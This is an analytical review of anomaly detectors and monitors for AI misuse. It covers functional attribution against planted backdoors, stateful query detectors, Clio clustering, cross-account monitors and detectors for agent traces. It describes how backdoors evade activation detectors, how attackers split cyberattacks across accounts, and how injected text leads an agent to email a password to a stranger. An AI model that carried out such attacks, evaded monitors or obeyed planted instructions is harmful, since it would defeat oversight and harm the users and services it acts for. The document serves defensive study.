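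The follow-up also measured the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the overall variation. This distance predicted the detectors' success well, and it was smaller in Llama. Detectors of this kind therefore seem to need the two ways of answering to produce clearly different activations, but a faulty rule might not produce such a difference.

It is also unclear how far the detectors' successes reflect the model's reasoning. They did well on modular addition with Mistral, although this model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so they may have picked up the kind of name in the prompt. They also did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree. This result fits a mechanistic detector, since the model could reach the same answer by two routes, but it also fits a detector of names.

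Detectors that could learn from the unlabelled test cases did better. For Mistral, the best of them had an average AUROC of 0.94, against 0.85 for the best detector that used only trusted cases. For Llama, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. An operator could use this approach to search old logs, but not to stop the first failure. The approach may also benefit from all the anomalies coming from Bob and so resembling each other.

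### Do the detectors make the same mistakes?

Anyone combining detectors needs to know whether they miss the same cases. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the results of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor when both used activations. The correlation was 0.60 when the local outlier factor used attribution instead.

These figures compare the detectors' AUROC across tasks and network layers, not their scores on single cases. A high correlation means that two detectors tend to succeed on the same tasks and at the same layers. Suppose each detector catches 90 of 100 Bob cases on the addition task and 50 of 100 on the sentiment task. Their results are perfectly correlated, but the ten Bob cases that one misses on the addition task could be among the 90 that the other catches. A correlation of 0.60 does not guarantee that the detectors complement each other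 on any particular task. When Johnston and colleagues simply combined the activations with the attribution estimates, the results did not improve.

### Functional attribution

Attackers can evade detectors that read activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML 2026) therefore looks at the weights instead. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a small change to the weights that disturbs one should also disturb the other. For example, a network may recognise aeroplanes by their wings. A change that weakens its ability to recognise wings makes it less sure about all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, but has less effect on a picture of a dog that it labels "aeroplane" because an attacker has added a chequered pattern.

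The method makes a long series of small random changes to the weights, while keeping them close to their original values and the model's performance on normal data high. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted case and on the new case. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the changed model gives to the original model's output, so nobody has to know the correct answer. The score is the average correlation between the new case's losses and those of the trusted cases:

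$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i;w_t),\,\ell(x;w_t)\big)$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is one of *n* trusted cases, *x* is the new case, *w<sub>t</sub>* are the weights after change *t*, and *ℓ* is the loss. This score is low for anomalous cases, whereas most anomaly scores are high for them.

The next table shows invented losses for one trusted case and two new ones after four changes to the weights.

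| Case | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New, normal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| New, with trigger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.07 |

The loss on the triggered case changes the most, but it does not rise and fall with the trusted loss. A correlation threshold of 0.5 would flag the triggered case and pass the normal one. A real test uses hundreds of changes, because four could easily produce a high or low correlation by chance.

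Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work with an approximation. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between two losses is roughly

$$g^{\top}(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g'$$

where *g* and *g′* are the gradients, which measure how quickly each loss changes with each weight. *H* describes how sharply the loss on trusted cases curves, *I* is the identity matrix, and *β* and *γ* control how far the weights can move. Take a model with only two weights, and suppose that *βH* + *γI* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a trusted case has the gradient (1, 0) and a normal new case has (2, 0), their covariance is 2/100 = 0.02. If a triggered case has the gradient (0, 3), its covariance with the trusted case is zero.

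In this example the first weight matters a great deal for normal performance and the second hardly matters. An attacker who wants a backdoor to go unnoticed has to avoid damaging normal performance, so the backdoor should depend mostly on weights like the second one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on a network of about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions in weight space to capture 90 per cent of the squared gradient for normal images, and 1,605 for triggered images. The theory predicts that detection works when a particular ratio exceeds 1. Here the ratio was 1.15, only slightly above that threshold. They leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

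### Results on planted backdoors

On BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors, Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested seven attacks on up to four sets of images. The best of their methods that judge images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. These figures are "defence effectiveness ratings", not AUROC. The rating is calculated by adding 1 to the fall in the attack's success rate, subtracting any fall in normal accuracy, and halving the result, so having no defence would score 0.5. If a defence reduces an attack's success from 95 to 5 per cent and accuracy from 93 to 88 per cent, its rating is (1 + 0.90 − 0.05)/2 = 0.925.

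The comparison uses the threshold that gives each detector its highest rating, and an operator who had never seen the attack could not identify that threshold. The models compared also had the trigger in 5 per cent of their training images. When only 0.1 per cent of the images contained it, the best rating was 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest rival. Part of the drop may come from the rating itself, because it cannot be high if the attack seldom worked in the first place.

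The language models were trained with backdoors that replace the normal reply with a fixed hostile sentence. The trigger was either a tag in the prompt or, in a harder version, a biography of a software engineer. The table gives AUROC for the fully trained models.

| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector that reads activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
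| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, built to evade activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software engineer result is impressive because the trigger is ordinary text that a model has to interpret. But the fixed hostile reply makes these tests easier than the diamond problem. The method measures the loss on the model's own reply, and that hostile reply is plainly unlike the varied, helpful replies in the trusted set. A simple check on the output would probably catch it too. The image tests are closer to ARC's proposal because a triggered image gets the same label as many normal ones.

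The backdoor in the last row was built to evade Mahalanobis detectors, not functional attribution, so the result does not show how well the method would work against an adaptive attacker. Each test also used only 313 normal cases, too few to measure a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, let alone the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson required of intrusion detectors.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on Alice and Bob, and it separated them perfectly. But they tested it only on arithmetic, where simpler detectors already do very well. The test questions were also no harder than the trusted ones, and the detector could compare the test cases with each other. Testing it on populations and sentiment, where the earlier detectors failed on Llama, would be more informative.

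More encouragingly, a few mislabelled cases in the trusted set need not ruin this kind of detector, at least for one image backdoor. The researchers added images containing the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set, so that the abnormal mechanism partly counted as normal. With the simple average as the score, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1 per cent of the trusted images contained the trigger, and to 0.931 at 5 per cent.

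### The cost of changing the weights

The method must rerun the model after every change to the weights. With 1,000 changes on one H100, a powerful AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on the Gemma model. At 12 seconds per case, a service with a million conversations a day would need about 139 of these chips just for the detector. In the image tests, 250 changes worked nearly as well as the full number, so a language-model service might cut the computation to about a quarter.

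Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation detector that takes little compute, set to a low threshold, to select conversations for a more compute-intensive check. This would do little against the software engineer backdoor, on which Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance. If the detector selected 10 per cent of all conversations, it would probably select little more than 10 per cent of the triggered ones, which is only slightly better than random selection.

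### How well backdoors represent natural failures

Researchers test detection methods on backdoors because they have no reliable way to obtain models that become deceptive on their own. ARC argues that any good method should detect backdoors, so failing to detect them is a strong reason to doubt a method. Success is weaker evidence that a method works, because a planted backdoor differs from a natural failure in ways that make it easier to find.

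A backdoor is added to a model that otherwise works normally, and its trigger is absent from normal inputs. The theory behind functional attribution relies on this separation. Christiano's paperclip model, by contrast, would use the same knowledge and planning to tell the truth and to lie, so changing its weights might well affect both. ARC hopes that a detector could still tell the two apart by the decision to lie, but a backdoor experiment does not test this.

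The trusted set is also easier to assemble for a backdoor, because the tester can leave out the trigger. If a model subtly flatters its users from the start, flattery may be part of how it produced the trusted replies, and further flattery would look normal. A reviewer who checks only whether those replies are acceptable may not notice the flattery.

ARC suggests a more natural test, which uses behaviour that a language model already produces for more than one reason, without researchers having built the difference in. For example, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model does not know the answer, or because the model represents the character as someone who would not know it. The detector would learn from cases of the first kind and have to flag cases of the second, even though the wrong answers may look identical.

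## Finding misuse across many requests and accounts

In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, against thirty targets around the world. They divided the operation into small jobs that looked like ordinary defensive work, such as "map this system" and "validate these credentials". Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) recount the case in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* and note that Anthropic later recognised the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

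A guard model that reads each request by itself will probably pass it, since system administrators ask for the same things every day. An anomaly detector that reads single requests has nothing to flag either, because only the combination is unusual. The detector has to store earlier requests and compare new ones with them.

### A series of nearly identical pictures

Researchers first tried comparing requests to detect attacks on image classifiers. An attacker without a copy of the network can search for an adversarial example by submitting a picture, noting the label, changing the picture slightly and submitting it again. This usually takes thousands of queries. Few honest users send thousands of nearly identical pictures, so the pattern can reveal an attack even when each picture looks ordinary.

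Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that keeps a history for each account. A small neural network, *E*, encodes every picture as 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy. The detector then finds the *k* most similar earlier pictures from the same account and averages their distances from the new one:

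$$D(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert$$

Suppose *k* is 3, the threshold is 1, and the network encodes each picture as only two numbers. One user has sent pictures at (0, 0), (5, 1) and (2, 7), and now sends one at (8, 6). Its average distance from the earlier three is about 7.3, so the detector lets it through. An attacker has sent pictures at (4, 4), (4.1, 4) and (4, 4.2), and now sends one at (4.1, 4.1). Its average distance is about 0.13, so the detector flags it. Unlike most anomaly detectors, which flag cases that are too far from earlier ones, this one flags cases that are too close, because normal users send varied pictures.

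Chen and colleagues set *k* to 50 and tested two standard attacks on small photographs. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but one set off an average of 6,377 alarms and the other 288. If the operator closes an account after each alarm, the attacker needs about that many accounts. Both attacks set off one alarm for every 51 queries, which is almost the fastest rate possible, because the detector clears the account's history after an alarm and needs 50 stored pictures before it can raise another. The most effective attack Chen and colleagues designed to evade the detector still set off 97 alarms.

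They set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of the training pictures would raise an alarm if one user sent them all. That would be about 50 false alarms in 50,000 pictures, and one alarm is enough to close an account. They acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

### Fingerprints in Blacklight

Attackers with many accounts can switch to a new one after each alarm. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each picture with recent pictures from all accounts. To make this fast enough, it compares compact fingerprints of the pictures instead of computing distances between them.

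A toy picture with eight pixel values shows how the fingerprints work. The detector first divides each value by 50 and drops the remainder, which removes very small changes. It then slides a window of three values along the result, which gives six overlapping segments. A hash function turns each segment into a number that is practically impossible to convert back. The three highest numbers form the fingerprint. The hash values in this table are invented.

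| Picture | Pixel values | After division | Fingerprint | Matches with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 12, 60, 130, 135, 70, 20, 15, 210 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 4 | 92, 87, 68 | |
| Every value changed slightly | 14, 63, 128, 131, 74, 22, 11, 207 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 4 | 92, 87, 68 | 3 of 3 |
| Last value changed more | 12, 60, 130, 135, 70, 20, 15, 160 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 3 | 92, 87, 54 | 2 of 3 |
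| Unrelated picture | 200, 90, 40, 10, 110, 180, 220, 65 | 4, 1, 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 96, 83, 75 | 0 of 3 |

If the detector flags any picture that shares more than half of an earlier fingerprint, it flags the second and third pictures but not the last. Blacklight itself keeps 50 hash values and flags a picture that shares more than 25 with an earlier one. A small photograph has 3,053 segments of 20 values each. Changing one value affects at most 20 segments, so it usually leaves most of the fingerprint intact.

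Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four sets of images. Blacklight detected all of them, usually within two to seven queries, although one attack took up to 48 queries to detect. Its false positive rate was below 0.1 per cent. When the system rejected every flagged image, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the queries in the same attacks, as expected if it can raise only one alarm per 51 queries. An attacker who continued from new accounts succeeded against it at least 78 per cent of the time.

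These results are now mainly of historical interest because later attackers adapted. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) explains that a detector based only on similarity must often require very close matches to avoid false alarms, which leaves it vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. The paper's own detector also tracks how the classifier's scores change over a series of queries, and has a reported false positive rate of 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for other recent detectors. Both rates are far above the original 0.1 per cent, though the tests differ.

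Ordinary users sometimes send near-duplicates too. A security camera may produce thousands of almost identical frames, and a shop may photograph the same shoe in ten colours. The original tests measured false positives on standard image collections, so they give little indication of how often these customers' images would be wrongly flagged. A false alarm does little harm, though, because Blacklight rejects only the one picture and leaves the account open.

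### Grouping conversations with Clio

People can phrase the same request in countless ways, so fingerprints of this kind would miss most repetition in text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to group conversations by meaning. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic or the task the user wants done.
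2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. A language model gives each group, or cluster, a title and a description, and arranges the clusters under broader headings.

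In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 per cent under the correct broad topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, or about $490 a day for a service with a million daily conversations.

Clio has four privacy protections. The model leaves private details out of the conversation summaries, and then out of the cluster descriptions. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. Finally, another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

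The minimum sizes would also hide some of the misuse that a safety team most wants to find. If three accounts hold 400 conversations about the same fraud, Clio would remove the cluster because it has too few accounts, even though it has enough conversations. Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum sizes and the final audit when it uses Clio for safety, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

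### Coordinated accounts that passed individual checks

In one safety investigation, Clio produced a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found accounts being used to resell access to Claude.

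Tamkin and colleagues note that simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts. But Clio is only loosely an anomaly detector, since it has no threshold that separates normal clusters from abnormal ones. A large cluster may only mean that many people want help with homework. Staff have to notice that a cluster is odd, and Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. The paper gives no recall or false positive rate for this process, so the cases show that it can find coordinated misuse but not how often it does.

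Clio also cannot find a harmful request that occurs only once. Tamkin and colleagues list this among its basic limits, which is serious if a single answer could do great damage. Methods that depend on repetition can therefore supplement a detector that checks each request individually, but not replace it.

### Finding the primary detector's mistakes

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers, which are primary detectors. A language model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to possible errors.

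The classifiers often raised false alarms on requests for help with CVs, perhaps because these contain so much personal information. They also often raised them on programming questions related to security and on combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which are full of attacks and damage.

The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit content when the user asked for a translation of it. They flagged 60 per cent of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31 per cent in one about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treated the language model's ratings as correct, so some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless. A group of similar errors is much easier to fix than scattered ones, because the developer can collect examples and retrain the classifier on them.

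### Watching for patterns as they form

Clio analyses conversations after they happen, whereas Brown and colleagues built a monitor that connects related requests as they arrive, including those from different accounts. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then assigns the request to the nearest clusters, or starts a new one, and stores the most suspicious requests in each. If the sum of the highest scores in a cluster passes a threshold, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

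Suppose the standard monitor refuses requests that score above 0.8, and the system reviews a cluster when its three highest scores add up to more than 1.2. Three related requests from different accounts score 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. Each would pass by itself, but together they total 1.35 and trigger a review. If the attacker disguised the requests well enough to score 0.1 each, the total would be only 0.3 and the cluster would not be reviewed. The method therefore still depends on the standard monitor scoring the individual requests as at least slightly suspicious.

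Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks spread over many accounts and mixed with harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
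| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clusters help, but the false positive rate is still high. In a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful conversations, a rate of 1.47 per cent means about 400 wrongful refusals, more than the number of harmful conversations. Attacks are surely rarer than one conversation in 100 on a real service, and the advantage of clustering narrows as harmless traffic grows.

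Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months trying to evade it. They found ways to spread an attack over neighbouring clusters, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. The monitor also unexpectedly helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same prompt under new accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor does not solve the problem, since an attacker who makes enough effort can still avoid detection.

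### What companies have reported

Brown and colleagues also cite 2025 threat reports from OpenAI and Google as disclosures involving distributed misuse. The Claude Code case is limited evidence for detection across accounts because, as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out, Anthropic did not specify how the attackers had divided their activity between identities. The case does show that connecting separate sessions can reveal an operation.

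A larger example appeared in September 2026. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic alleged that Alibaba was using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and improve its own models with them. Traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. If all 3,500 accounts were active, that is an average of about 860 each, which a legitimate business with an automated service could easily match.

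Anthropic accused two other companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of sending their own customers' live conversations through Claude and training on the replies. This would be harder to recognise from the requests, because they came from real people with ordinary questions.

These are one company's allegations about its competitors. Anthropic's report on the period, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes its cases as notable and novel, not typical. Such reports cover only the operations a company found, so nobody can calculate recall from them.

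### One attacker or many users?

Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker needs something hard to get for each new account, such as a valid phone number or credit card. If accounts are easy to create, keeping a history for each one protects very little. Comparing requests across accounts helps, but 50 similar questions about network security might come from one attacker with 50 accounts or from 50 students with the same homework. The questions alone may not distinguish the two, so the operator needs other evidence, such as shared payment details or identical timing.

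Stricter identity checks would make accounts easier to link to each other, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that they reduce access and privacy. A person without a credit card might lose access to the service, and someone with a sensitive medical question might not want to ask it under their real name.

Delay in detecting a pattern matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. If a company is copying a model through three million exchanges a day, a week's delay gives it about 21 million more answers, but stopping it then still prevents it from collecting more. In a cyberattack, the last few steps may do most of the damage. In simulated attacks with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the clustering monitor's 99th-percentile detection time was about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor. Even 25 steps may be enough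 to break into a system.

### The privacy cost of keeping histories

A longer history reveals slower patterns, but it also exposes more about users if someone steals or misuses it. Chen and colleagues mention this risk as one reason to store encodings instead of pictures. Blacklight stores only hashed fingerprints, which are hard to reverse, and deletes them every day or two. A million fingerprints take up only about two gigabytes, so there is enough space to keep them longer. Deleting them erases the record of a patient attacker's earlier queries, but Li and colleagues estimated that the fastest attack they tested would take about three years if the attacker had to wait for daily resets.

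Text is harder to protect in this way. A hash can show that two pictures are nearly the same without revealing what is in them, but a system that groups conversations by meaning has to retain some of that meaning. An operator could keep summaries instead of full conversations, or delete everything except the suspicious requests. Either choice removes evidence that might matter later, especially for a kind of misuse that nobody yet knows to look for. Some customers also have agreements that Anthropic will retain none of their data, and Clio excludes trusted organisations of this kind from its safety investigations.

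## Monitoring the sessions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a payment service. One request can lead to hundreds of steps, so a single session may contain the kind of pattern that a chat service could find only by combining many conversations. The developer can record every step, but deciding which records are abnormal is harder.

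### What a trace contains

Developers call the record of a session a trace. They can produce one with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that under OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI applications, each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span, or timed step.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a paper on finding faults in agents, describes a span as a record of one step in a run. Each span has an identifier, a type, a status, a start time and a duration, and often includes the step's input and output. Some spans record memory use, guardrail decisions, or handoffs between agents. A typical run has tens to a few hundred spans.

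Suppose a user asks an agent to remind the project team of a deadline. The main steps of the trace might look like this:

| Step | Tool | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search memory | "report deadline" | "Friday, 5 p.m." |
| 2 | Send email | To the project team: "The report is due on Friday at 5 p.m." | Sent |

Now suppose an attacker plants instructions in a document that the agent reads, and the agent follows them, searching its memory for a password and emailing it to a stranger. The agent uses the same tools in the same order as before, so the theft shows only in the arguments and results of the tool calls.

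*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tests a detector that reads only the operations in a session. In practice, it flags any session in which the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends a message. It flagged 41.2 per cent of 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 language models. The recipient's address would have separated theft from ordinary work, but the detector did not use it.

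### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes baselines for employees and fixed programs, both of which have routines. For a person, the detector looks for a new device, an unfamiliar dataset, or activity at an hour when that person almost never works. For running code, it looks for a program that no machine in the organisation has run before or a new pattern of system calls.

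An agent has much less of a routine than an employee or a conventional program. It may repair software in the morning and collect travel prices in the afternoon, at whatever hour someone asks. Two runs of the same task can also differ, because the model chooses the steps each time. If the developer adds a tool or replaces the model, the old baseline may no longer apply. The detector therefore needs information about the agent's assigned task, which a job title or program name would partly provide for an employee or a program.

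Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports on a 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, a vendor of behavioural security products. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. About half had baselines for agents, compared with 76.2 per cent for user sign-ins. These figures are self-reported, and Abnormal AI has an interest in selling a remedy.

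Sometimes the team cannot tell which agent's baseline to use. A software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team may see the network traffic from such a session but struggle to work out which agent produced it.

### The system-call method applied to agents

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on agents that run on a user's own computer. The attacks corrupt the agent's memory, instructions or configuration, and can affect every later session. They are hard to recognise because the agent must update some of the same files, with the same permissions, in its normal work.

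The agent worked on coding, research, computer operations and general assistance. Chen and colleagues trained the detectors on 176 normal runs and measured false alarms on 60 others, drawn from 20 new scenarios. They also recorded 55 attacks. In 35 of these, malicious text led the model to make the harmful change itself. The researchers carried out the other 20 directly, using the agent's permissions.

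One of the detectors was STIDE, a later version of the system-call method that Forrest and colleagues introduced in 1996. It looks for sequences of six system calls that did not occur in normal runs of the same kind of work. Another, AIDE, checks whether files have changed. Two more apply a rule much like Denning's to each change in the agent's files:

$$\text{score}=\max\left(\frac{|s-\mu_s|}{\sigma_s},\ \frac{|q-\mu_q|}{\sigma_q}\right)$$

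Here *s* is the change in the file's size and *q* is the logarithm of the time since the last similar change. The means *μ* and standard deviations *σ* come from normal runs, and a score of 2 or more raises an alarm. Suppose additions to a memory file average 400 bytes, with a standard deviation of 150. An addition of 850 bytes scores at least 3, so the detector flags it. A malicious note of 450 bytes has a size score of only 0.33, so the detector misses it unless its timing is unusual.

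| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STIDE | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Size and timing, one baseline for all work | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Size and timing, a baseline for each kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |

STIDE flagged every attack, but it was useless as an alarm because it also flagged nearly every harmless run, even 26 of the 28 in which the agent did not touch its own files. In the 1996 experiments, the mail program's table of normal behaviour stopped growing after a few thousand calls. But an agent can run whatever commands a task seems to need, so new sequences probably keep appearing.

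AIDE flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent changed its own files and none of the others, so it reliably detects file changes but not attacks.

The size-and-timing detectors raised fewer false alarms, but they could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. The better one caught 20, or 36 per cent of all 55. Using a separate baseline for each kind of work, to account for the variety of an agent's tasks, prevented only three false alarms in 60 runs. With so few scenarios, that difference could easily be due to chance.

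### Detectors that read tool calls

System calls only indirectly reflect what an agent is trying to do. A detector can get more direct evidence from the agent's tool calls and their contents. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared the two kinds of information on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. The classifiers learned from both normal and attacked sessions, so they are closer to primary detectors than to anomaly detectors, but the comparison suggests what an anomaly detector should measure.

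| Information used | AUROC on new tasks | AUROC on familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a code for the arguments | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Meaning of the arguments and responses | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The contents clearly help. The last column comes from a random split of the sessions, so the same tasks appear in training and testing. Much of the apparent success with tool names and lengths therefore came from recognising the task rather than the attack. Even the result of 0.891 may be too favourable. The normal sessions came from eight language models, but the attacks all targeted one of them, so a classifier could have learned to recognise that model's style.

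Other evaluations are also more favourable to detectors than real use would be. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven such evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the mixed test sets.

One of the eleven was *Trajectory Guard* (2026), which uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar input badly, so its error can serve as an anomaly score. *Trajectory Guard* takes 32 milliseconds to check a sequence of steps, compared with more than 550 for a language model acting as judge. Its F1 score on artificial benchmarks was between 0.88 and 0.94.

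Abbasi and colleagues report that about 45 per cent of the cases in their mixed test set were anomalies. A detector with 90 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall on that set would have a false positive rate of about 8 per cent. If only 2 per cent of sessions were anomalous, the same detector's precision would fall to about 18 per cent because, as Axelsson argued for network intrusions, false alarms from the many normal sessions would outnumber correct detections.

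Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. One detector used the agent's choice of tools and ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of steps. It had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77 per cent of attacks and flagged 19 per cent of harmless sessions. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would raise about 15 correct alarms and 188 false ones.

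New tools caused more false alarms. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, this detector's false positive rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent, and the rate for a detector that followed the sequence of calls rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. Both detectors had learned from labelled attacks, but an anomaly detector that learned only from normal sessions would probably have a similar problem, since it would not have seen the new tools either. The effect resembles the false alarms on Swahili conversations in MOOD.

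Replacing one tool name in five with an "unknown" marker during training taught the sequence detector to handle names it did not recognise, and removed most of the extra false alarms. Its false positive rate then stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. It still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless sessions as more tools disappeared, because it had lost useful information.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, another collection of agent sessions. AlignmentCheck did much better without training on either collection. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it flagged 90 per cent of the hijacked sessions and 17 per cent of the harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 88 and 4 per cent. If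 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, about 10 per cent of the sessions flagged with Llama would be attacks, compared with 32 per cent of those flagged with Claude.

AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the request, so it does not need a baseline of normal behaviour. But it has to call a large model at every step, which is expensive for a service with many long sessions.

### Google's three layers

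Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, reduces this cost by using a statistical detector to choose the sessions that a language model reads. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives Google's example of an agent that looks up items in a shop's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly from different starting points until it has copied the whole catalogue. The session may contain no errors and no explicit breach of the rules.

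1. Lightweight statistical and machine-learning models scan all the traffic. They flag this session because of the number of calls and their repetition.
2. A language model reads the full exchange. It concludes that someone is systematically copying the catalogue, and writes an explanation.
3. If the case needs a closer look, a further analysis examines the individual tool calls, with their parameters and the state of the agent at each one.

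In the example, the system reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95 per cent. It recommends measures such as limiting how often the user can call the tool. The 95 per cent is the system's own estimate for this finding and does not mean that 95 per cent of such findings are correct.

This is a serial arrangement with the anomaly detector first. The language model is more flexible than a list of signatures, so it has a better chance of recognizing an unfamiliar attack. But it only reads sessions that the first layer flags as anomalous. The password theft in the earlier example took one memory search and one email, so a detector that counts calls would be unlikely to flag it.

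The analysis runs outside the live path, so the agent carries on without waiting for the result. This avoids delays, but the system cannot stop the action it is examining. If its developer has set this up, an application can retrieve the findings and use them to block later tool calls or end a later turn.

Suppose the catalogue has 20,000 items and the agent makes one call a second, copying 100 items each time, so the whole catalogue takes 200 seconds to copy. If a finding arrives after one minute and the application blocks the tool immediately, the user has 6,000 items and the other 14,000 are safe. If it arrives after four minutes, the user already has the whole catalogue. Google Cloud describes the assessments as "near real-time" but does not give a typical delay. For a single payment or deletion, even a few seconds may be too long.

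Neither Google's overview nor Help Net Security's article gives a recall or false positive rate. Google is working on a feature that would let customers define their own anomalies and test those definitions on past traffic. These tests could show a customer how many alarms to expect, but would reveal missed attacks only if the customer already knew of attacks in that traffic.

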